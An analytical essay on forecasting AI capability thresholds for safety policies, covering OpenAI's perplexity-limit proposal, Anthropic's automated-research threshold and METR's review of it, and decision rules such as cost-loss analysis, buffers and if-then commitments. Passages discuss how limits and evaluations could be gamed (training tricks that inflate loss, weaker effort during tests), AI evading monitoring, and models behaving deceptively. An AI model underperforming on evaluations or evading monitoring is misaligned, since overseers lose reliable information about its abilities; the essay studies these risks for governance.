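It is also hard to forecast when the industry will reach a given loss. OpenAI published results for 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from about 0.90, the level of OpenAI's o3 model, to 0.70 would take nine years at the old pace and 16 months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

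On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the measure part of a broader plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't give a value for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking it.

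Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. To show how much a model's loss misses by leaving out reinforcement learning, he compared OpenAI's losses with the models' AECI scores, which Faisal reports as follows.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, about a year and a half of progress at the rate Anthropic has measured for its own models. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound, a serious fault in a safety limit.

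A limit on perplexity could still slow capability gains. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied downloadable reasoning models. Among those with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, and companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning once they could no longer improve pretraining. Kaplan thinks that shift could be dangerous, because flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents with AI models.

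His other objection is that companies could easily cheat. At almost no cost, they could change the training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, according to a Chinese news report on his reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained never to output the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a letter that does occur in real text. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

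Companies' figures are hard to compare, even when reported honestly, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log score of 12, but one divides it into 15 tokens and the other into 20. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 0.6. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple common limit would stop Anthropic first. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fix much of this with a shared test set. They support the proposal despite its faults, partly because a number is harder for a company to manipulate than a written argument that its model is safe. They would also restrict research on better training methods, so that companies couldn't save up improvements during a pause and advance very quickly when it ended.

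Kaplan supports sharing loss data, but he would also track what fully trained models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures are more closely related than loss to the dangers that a limit is meant to prevent, but a developer can't predict them as accurately from small training runs. It might have to train a model to find out that it was over the limit.

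## What happened when Anthropic defined a threshold by the rate of progress?

Anthropic's policy already had a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research, one of the measures Kaplan recommends. On 10 November 2026 the company told prospective shareholders that it had met this threshold. It based that decision on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in its existing models.

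The threshold combines the two kinds of forecast. Anthropic can estimate and extrapolate the rate of AI progress as a quantity, but the policy sets the threshold at a doubling of that rate, so whether it has been crossed is a yes-or-no question.

### What counts as doubling

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company can meet the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automating research. Anthropic will conclude this has happened if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than causes such as more staff or compute, and even greater acceleration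 must seem likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Eighteenfold growth, twice the usual ninefold, would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate (ln 18 / ln 9). Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress either.

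To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Suppose a capability index used to rise 14 points a year, would now rise only 7 without AI, and still rises 14 with it. AI would have doubled the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, but the index would be rising no faster than before, so Anthropic would not have met the threshold.

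Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026 to settle this kind of case, reasoning that progress might just continue at a steady pace if a slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling out the help from AI. It had already revised the definition in April, five weeks after the February rewrite, to bring it closer to what Anthropic had originally intended. It then summarised the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, and Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because of the revisions, Anthropic's April and August assessments used slightly different tests.

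### Slope ratios and the breakpoint

A *slope ratio* is the recent rate of improvement on a capability index divided by an earlier rate. An analyst picks a breakpoint date and estimates the two rates by fitting one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it. If the index rises by the same number of points each time effective compute grows ninefold, a slope ratio of 2 is the doubling that the policy describes.

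Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's trend in April, and Anthropic got slope ratios for it from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. A made-up example shows how the range can be so wide. A developer releases a model every four months, and each scores four points more than the last, a rate of 12 points a year. Then the newest model gains ten points instead of four.

| Breakpoint | Models on the recent line | Recent slope | Slope ratio |
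|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months before the newest model | 2 | 30 points a year | 2.5 |
| 8 months before | 3 | 21 points a year | 1.75 |
| 12 months before | 4 | 17.4 points a year | 1.45 |

With the latest breakpoint, the newest model has the most influence and the ratio is above 2, but the recent line depends on only two models. If the ten-point gain was a one-time jump and the next three models go back to gaining four points each, the ratio in the first row falls from 2.5 to 1.3.

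There may be no correct breakpoint, because progress may have sped up gradually rather than on a single date. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had sped up, it found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best overall. But several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

Most of Anthropic's range for the slope of Mythos Preview was above 2. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

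The argument is plausible, because Anthropic's staff had only weaker models when they did most of the research behind Mythos Preview. But it also means that any speed-up from Mythos Preview, which became available to staff only in February, would appear only in later models. The April index was therefore very weak evidence of how much the model was helping their research.

### From "less than 2" to "roughly 2"

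METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's evidence on automated research. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, but it disagreed with Anthropic's argument. It found that a survey of Anthropic's staff had too few participants and answers that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. It asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which are measures that change earlier than the abilities of finished models do.

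Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic now used leading indicators and put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had been key to sustaining the faster trends. Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

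*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the fuller private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which would also be true of 1.2.

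METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not test those models itself. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's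 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) report the study's main estimates, which compare recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Current rate divided by the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
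| METR's overall judgement about well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates METR's uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

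METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's trend could be the better guide. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, so a normal pace afterwards would look like acceleration. This fits the earlier evidence that Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and was catching up.

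However, some of the acceleration probably goes beyond a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit one step up at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. Adding the unreleased models makes that account much harder to defend and raises the slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who track only released models would therefore have missed part of the evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one and did not plan to release it.

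### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

The threshold also depends on the cause of the acceleration, which is harder to measure than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

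In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. Even if the estimates were accurate, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments produce nothing useful.

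The policy requires double the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, so METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration affects how close the company was to the threshold. Suppose the earlier rate was 1 and the current rate is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the added 0.9, the rate without AI would be about 1.2, and the current rate is only 1.6 times that. On this reading of the policy, Anthropic was further from the threshold than the 1.9 ratio between the current and earlier rates suggests.

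This calculation treats a rough guess as a measurement, and the policy's wording allows other readings. The policy separately requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, which would be an odd requirement if the comparison had already removed every other cause. Two people could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met its threshold.

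### The announcement of 10 November

Anthropic told investors about the threshold in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

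On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and the overall pace of its progress. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic said that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

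The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model and the prospectus describes the direction of the company's research. But the difference affects what Anthropic must do. Under its policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Its promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors uses the same term. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through its expectations, the external review rule may not yet apply to any of its models. The promise to delay also covers models that Anthropic is about to build, so the November announcement is more relevant to that promise, though Anthropic must still be clearly ahead of its competitors for the promise to apply.

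Meeting the threshold also triggers several plans that do not depend on competitors. Anthropic intends to do ambitious security research and to log all critical AI development activity, using AI to check the logs for threats from people and AI systems. It will also test its models' alignment systematically and try to get better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. The policy sets no deadline for these plans and does not require a pause. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

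Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, so the company had not yet replaced the definition it used in November.

### Which side of 2?

METR's estimates are much more informative about the size of the acceleration than about whether the ratio is above 2. If we treat its main AECI interval as a rough probability distribution with a median of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. If the median were 2.1, the chance would be a little over 60%. A change in the estimate well within the margin of error would therefore reverse the answer on whether the policy's threshold has been crossed.

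The same estimate is useful for planning. At the old rate of ninefold growth a year, the sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy would last just under ten months. At 1.5 times that rate, the bottom of METR's interval, it would last 6.5 months, and at 2.8 times, the top, 3.5 months. The range is wide, but anywhere in it Anthropic would have at least three months less to prepare than at the old rate.

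By contrast, whether progress just misses or just passes the threshold hardly matters in practice. The buffer would last about four or five days longer at 1.97 times the baseline rate than at 2.03 times. Yet Anthropic could truthfully say "less than a factor of 2" at 1.97, while at 2.03 it would have to announce a crossing, provided the acceleration met the other conditions.

Knowledgeable people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote on 6 November that it appeared to have done so already. She works at METR, but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Most of the researchers in METR's review leaned towards a different conclusion, but they were judging Anthropic's position on 15 July, while she also had evidence up to October. She also summarised the definition as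 progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which leaves out the comparison with the rate expected now without AI. Because the estimate was so close to 2, either difference could change the answer.

Anthropic's announcement four days later did not prove Cotra right, because Anthropic based its statement that the threshold had been met on what it expected to happen. Cotra had concluded from METR's evidence that the threshold had "already been crossed".

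Mowshowitz was not surprised by an acceleration of about twofold and made only minor changes to his forecasts. He was more surprised by how many people had failed to expect it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had forecast the size of the speed-up for the year at only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's central estimate was well above that range, although METR said that 1.3 would not surprise it. Anyone who shared Greenblatt's estimate would also have given a low probability that Anthropic would soon reach double the old rate.

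### Waiting for the trend to appear

Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Researchers develop a method, use it to train a model, and then test the model, so an increase in the index reflects work done months earlier. Analysts also need results from several models to tell a new trend from a single jump.

Suppose the baseline rate is 13.6 index points a year, as Anthropic estimated for its older models, and individual models typically miss the trend line by two points. Suppose also that a developer tests a new model every two months. After six months it has four models on the new line, and the standard error of the slope is about 5.4 points a year. The difference between 1.5 times and double the old rate is 6.8 points a year, so the developer could not reliably tell the two apart. After a year it would have seven models and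 a standard error of about 2.3 points a year, and could distinguish them fairly well. If the rate had doubled, its models would by then have improved as much as they would have in two years at the old rate.

These figures assume the old slope is known exactly, so the real delay would probably be longer. They also leave out the time between the research and the first test of a finished model. A rule that required a clear doubling on the index would therefore take effect long after the research had sped up, and the safeguards would come even later.

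The words "or expect" are meant for this situation, since they let Anthropic act on leading indicators and forecasts. But the policy doesn't specify how likely the doubling must be or when it must happen. If "expect" means at least a 50% chance, a forecaster who accepts the 40% figure above would conclude that Anthropic hasn't met the threshold. A more cautious developer might act at 20%. The missing date matters even more, because someone confident that AI will eventually automate research could have said years ago that they expected progress to double.

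Anthropic's decision is therefore a threshold forecast without a stated probability or deadline. According to Zinner, Anthropic also doesn't identify the future models in the prospectus or state how much acceleration it expects from them. If progress in 2027 is 1.7 times the old rate, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong, Anthropic had given it only a moderate probability, or Anthropic meant a later model.

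### Forecasts that outsiders cannot check

METR saw evidence that the public did not, including forecasts of how a future model would score on various measures. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's reports. METR said that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it could not describe the forecasts.

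Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company who is responsible for its scaling policy, made a similar argument in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check.

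Anthropic has a serious reason to withhold some details. Publishing a forecast that reveals which training methods it expects to work could help competitors move faster, which could increase the danger the threshold is meant to track. But this reason is much stronger for methods than for a bare estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic allowed METR to publish an estimate of the current rate, with a central value of about 2 and a range from 1.3 to 3, but it has not given a similar estimate for the future models on which its decision depends.

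Anthropic's policy requires it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and external reviewers see nearly everything in them, so both groups can check more than the public can. METR took no payment for its assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and kept control of its conclusions. Even so, it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR published its work before the 10 November decision, so the work does not assess Anthropic's reasons for it.

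Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report and whatever else Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know about the acceleration. If Congress kept the forecasts confidential, some people outside the company could examine them without its competitors seeing them.

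## How should a safety policy use each kind of forecast?

Forecasts matter to a safety policy only if they can change what the developer does. One decision comes up repeatedly: whether to start building a safeguard now or wait. Meteorologists have long studied a similar choice. In the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century, a person can pay a cost *C* to protect against an event such as ice on a road, or do nothing and suffer a loss *L* if it happens. If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while acting costs *C* whatever happens. To keep average costs down, the person should act when

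*p* > *C*/*L*.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, a false alarm costs the village $60. A wolf that eats three sheep worth $200 each costs it $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false.

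For an AI developer, *p* is the chance that a model will cross a capability threshold before the matching safeguard is ready. *C* is the extra cost of starting work now, which is usually less than the safeguard's full price, because the developer will probably need the safeguard eventually anyway. *L* is the average loss that an early start would avoid. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for dangers with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage. If an unprotected model had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, *L* would be $1 billion. If starting early cost $100 million, the cost-loss ratio would be one-tenth, the same as the shepherd boy's.

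### A 12-point example

Suppose a developer's best model is 12 points below a threshold on a capability index, and the index has been rising 12 points a year. The next model is due in six months. The safeguard also takes six months to build, so it will be ready in time only if work starts now. The developer expects the next model to gain 6 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The probability that it gains at least 12 points and crosses the threshold is about 7%, because 12 is 1.5 standard deviations above the expected gain. Waiting would cost $67 million on average, less than the $100 million cost of starting early, so the developer should wait.

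Suppose the developer then sees evidence that AI is speeding up its research, and estimates a 30% chance that the trend has doubled. If it has, the expected gain is 12 points and the chance of crossing the threshold is 50%. The overall chance of crossing is 0.7 × 6.7% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 20%. Waiting would now cost $197 million on average, so the developer should start work.

| Chance that the trend has doubled | Expected gain | Chance of crossing | Average cost of waiting | Decision |
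|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 points | 6.7% | $67 million | Wait |
| 5% | 6.3 points | 8.8% | $88 million | Wait |
| 10% | 6.6 points | 11.0% | $110 million | Start |
| 30% | 7.8 points | 19.7% | $197 million | Start |

The most likely trend is 12 points a year in every row, so a developer that recorded only its best guess would never see a reason to change its plans. But about an 8% chance that the trend has doubled is enough to change the decision.

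The example is simple because the next model arrives just as the safeguard would be ready. If another model came out after three months, a safeguard started now would not be ready in time, and the developer could avoid the loss only by holding that model back.

### Setting a buffer in points

A developer can forecast the size of the next gain and act whenever a model comes within a set distance of the threshold. Anthropic took this approach in 2023 with its sixfold buffer, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are the closest current version.

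In the example, a developer that accepted at most a 10% chance of an unprotected crossing would need a buffer of 11.1 points on the old trend. Its best model is 12 points from the threshold, just outside the buffer, so it would wait. With a 30% chance of a doubled trend, the buffer would be 14.2 points, and the developer would start work. These are the same decisions as before, because a buffer calculated this way is the probability rule expressed in index points.

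Buffers are easy to use because staff can compare a test result with a fixed number instead of debating probabilities each time. Outsiders can also check later whether models gained more between tests than the buffer allowed for. But someone has to choose the width, and Anthropic abandoned its own figure. A fixed buffer also becomes too narrow if progress speeds up, and it protects only against gains on the scale that the developer measures. GPT-6 Astra, for example, suddenly succeeded on Zero Energy while gaining only four index points.

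### Acting at a stated probability

A policy could instead state the probability at which the developer must act, though none of the main developers' policies contains such a rule. The nearest proposal is in *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which recommends that developers both test current models and forecast future abilities. It would define safety levels by the yearly probability of a catastrophe, before counting the effect of safeguards.

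They took their figures from other industries, where the highest tolerated risk of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. They tentatively suggest that one of Anthropic's higher safety levels should begin somewhere in that range, and the level below it at a hundredth of the chosen figure. These probabilities of disaster can be converted into probabilities of crossing a capability threshold. If an unprotected model past the threshold had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require action at a 1% chance of crossing, which is ten times as strict as the cost-loss rule in the example.

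A stated probability is useful mainly because it lets forecasters estimate the chance of crossing the threshold and leaves whoever is responsible for the policy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who gives a warning without a probability has already made assumptions about other people's costs and losses. Publishing a number also exposes disagreements that words like "unlikely" hide.

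The objection is that nobody can check very small probabilities, because a developer would need thousands of comparable cases to learn whether its 1-in-10,000 estimates were accurate. Even the baseline risk is uncertain. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 100 a year for a biological catastrophe without AI, and warn that companies could pick whichever baseline study suits them. A trigger at 10% or 20% is easier to evaluate, because events with those probabilities happen often enough to build up a record.

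### Acting on test results alone

Both of these designs depend on predictions, which many people distrust. An *if-then commitment*, which requires certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, appears to avoid them. The main argument for this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) is that people don't have to agree about whether the danger is near. Someone who expects the danger next year should support the commitment because it will soon bring in protections, and someone who thinks the danger will never come should support it because it will require little beyond the testing.

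Karnofsky allows for a buffer, so that protections begin when tests suggest a model is getting close to a threshold. He also suggests that a company could use its internal predictions to plan when each protection must be ready. So although people often read this as a proposal to act on tests alone, none of the main writers on the subject clearly holds that view.

Waiting for a test to show a crossing would also be hard to carry out. In the 12-point example, the developer would have to hold the model back for six months or release it unprotected. Test results also need interpreting. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and found that its uncertainty also gave it only a weak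 case for asking other companies and governments to act.

A rule based only on tests still relies on a forecast, because whoever picks the passing score makes a judgement, written down or not, about how likely danger is and how the costs compare. According to *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, the best cut-off for an alarm depends on the prior probability of danger and on the cost-loss ratio, even when everyone agrees on how the signal behaves. Suppose safe models score about 50 on a test and dangerous ones about 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. With a cost-loss ratio of one-tenth, the developer should raise the alarm at a score of 64 if it thought beforehand that the chance of danger was 5%, and at 53 if it thought the chance was 30%.

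Another criticism is that companies might not keep their commitments. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists hypothetical commitments from 2020, such as pausing if an AI seemed to behave deceptively. It argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and that companies should now pause as if they had made those commitments. Developers could reply that some of the 2020 thresholds would have been badly chosen, but they could say that about any threshold, which is a good reason to settle in advance who decides whether a model has crossed it.

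### A ladder of earlier thresholds

The remaining option is to replace a single threshold with a series of lower ones that are easier to measure. Karnofsky proposes something close to this. He would define each dangerous ability by a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers would mostly use cheaper tests that a model must be able to pass before it could pass the limit eval. He also left some abilities off his list of thresholds because other abilities would give early warning of them. But he doesn't attach a separate duty to each cheaper test, so a series of thresholds that each carry a duty is again only a possible design.

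Forecasters can learn more from a series of thresholds than from a single one. Suppose the developer in the example adds thresholds at 4 and 8 points above its current model.

| Gain needed | Chance on the old trend | Chance on the doubled trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 69% | 98% |
| 8 points | 31% | 84% |
| 12 points | 7% | 50% |

If the next model gains at least 8 points, the developer should raise its estimated probability of a doubled trend from 30% to 54%. If the model gains less than 4, that probability should fall to about 3%. A single threshold at 12 would give the developer much less information, because the model would probably not reach it on the old trend and would have an even chance of not reaching it on the doubled one.

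The developer could also spread its spending across the thresholds. Hiring and design often take a long time but cost relatively little, so it could start them at a low threshold and leave the expensive construction until a higher one.

The weakness of this approach is that a model may pass several thresholds at once. Cheap tests are also informative mainly when a model fails them. Models outscored expert virologists on a written test before a trial found any clear benefit to novices in a laboratory, so a developer that treated the written test as the last step before danger would have overreacted. Even a failure is reassuring only if the tested ability is a prerequisite for the dangerous result, which a capable model might reach by a route the test designers hadn't considered.

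### Does a probability leave out the size of the loss?

All four designs end in a yes-or-no decision, and the cost-loss rule uses a single number, *L*, to represent everything that could go wrong. The statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb thinks this is a serious mistake. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who says the market will probably rise but has bet on a fall. The trader is being consistent, because betting on an unlikely fall can be profitable on average if the fall would be very large.

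The mathematical version compares two quantities. If *X* is the size of the loss, with density *f*, the average contribution of losses above a level *K* is

∫ *x f*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *K* upwards.

People often approximate the expected loss from outcomes above *K* as *K* × P(*X* > *K*), which treats every loss above *K* as if it were exactly *K*. For a bell curve this makes little difference. At the level that losses exceed 1% of the time, the true figure is about 15% higher. But some quantities follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*α*), and the true figure is then *α*/(*α* − 1) times the approximation. When *α* is 1.16, which corresponds to the saying that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the true figure is more than seven times the approximation.

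The 12-point example has a mild form of this problem, even though it uses only bell curves. A 30% chance of a doubled trend makes a crossing almost three times as likely, but it raises the model's average distance past the threshold, counting zero when it doesn't cross, almost fivefold. If harm grows with that distance, a developer that looked only at the probability would underestimate how much worse its position had become.

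The problem is much worse for the harm itself. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts *α* for pandemics well below 1, where the formula gives no finite average. The world's population limits the number of deaths, but the average still depends heavily on the worst cases, which nobody has observed. The $1 billion in the example is therefore much less reliable than the 20%.

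Taleb's targets include the forecasting tournaments of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that their programme was meant to help American intelligence analysts answer questions that would resolve soon, not to measure extreme risks. Experts chose questions they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. Tetlock and his colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, because better forecasters can catch the same number of real dangers with fewer false alarms, and policymakers can still choose how cautious to be.

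To catch 84% of real events, superforecasters would raise false alarms on roughly 50% of non-events, and ordinary forecasters on roughly 67%. Suppose a developer makes 100 decisions, ten of which involve a real crossing, and that starting early costs one unit while missing a crossing costs ten. Always starting early would cost 100 units, as would never doing so. Following the ordinary forecasters would cost about 85 units, and following the superforecasters about 69.

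Tetlock and colleagues also argue that even a cautious policy has to rely on probabilities. Without some judgement of what is likely, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. But they concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that neither side knows at what point they stop helping. For extreme risks, they would ask forecasters for full probability distributions and score them with the log score.

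Tetlock asked what an American president would have done if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues were unconvinced, and asked whether any decision would change if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea moved from 15% to 17%. Under the cost-loss rule, a new estimate changes the decision if *C*/*L*, the ratio of a precaution's cost to the loss it would prevent, lies between the old estimate and the new one. Many precautions have ratios between 1% and 10%, and far fewer have ratios between 15% and 17%, so the change in the pandemic estimate would affect more decisions.

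The two men can't even agree about the paper they wrote together, Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. Tetlock remembers it as recognising that the approaches are complementary, and Taleb says it meant the exact opposite. But an equation in Taleb's reply suggests a partial reconciliation:

average loss from events above *K* = *K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*,

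with the integral again running from *K* upwards. The added term is a sum of threshold probabilities, one for every level above *K*. A forecaster who gives probabilities for several higher thresholds therefore supplies much of the information about size that a single probability leaves out. The highest threshold still leaves a gap, and Taleb notes that an exact match would take an infinite series of bets. For a safety policy, it follows that forecasters should estimate how far past a threshold the next model might go, as well as whether it will cross.

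Taleb also says that managing risk depends more on changing the possible losses than on forecasting well. This is good advice when *L* is so uncertain. For example, Karnofsky says that tight enough controls on DNA synthesis might make biological weapons infeasible even for someone with expert help. Such controls would reduce the loss whether or not anyone predicted the crossing correctly.

### Gaming, self-interest and false alarms

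Any number that triggers a burdensome duty gives a developer a reason to keep that number low. With a buffer, it could choose benchmarks on which its models improve slowly, or put less effort into getting the best performance during tests. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity have a similar weakness. Some of this can happen without bad intentions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, warns that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and ignore its purpose. Gaming would be harder if outsiders chose some of the tests and kept them secret until the model was finished, and if one of the expensive tests were occasionally run to check whether the cheap ones still predict its result.

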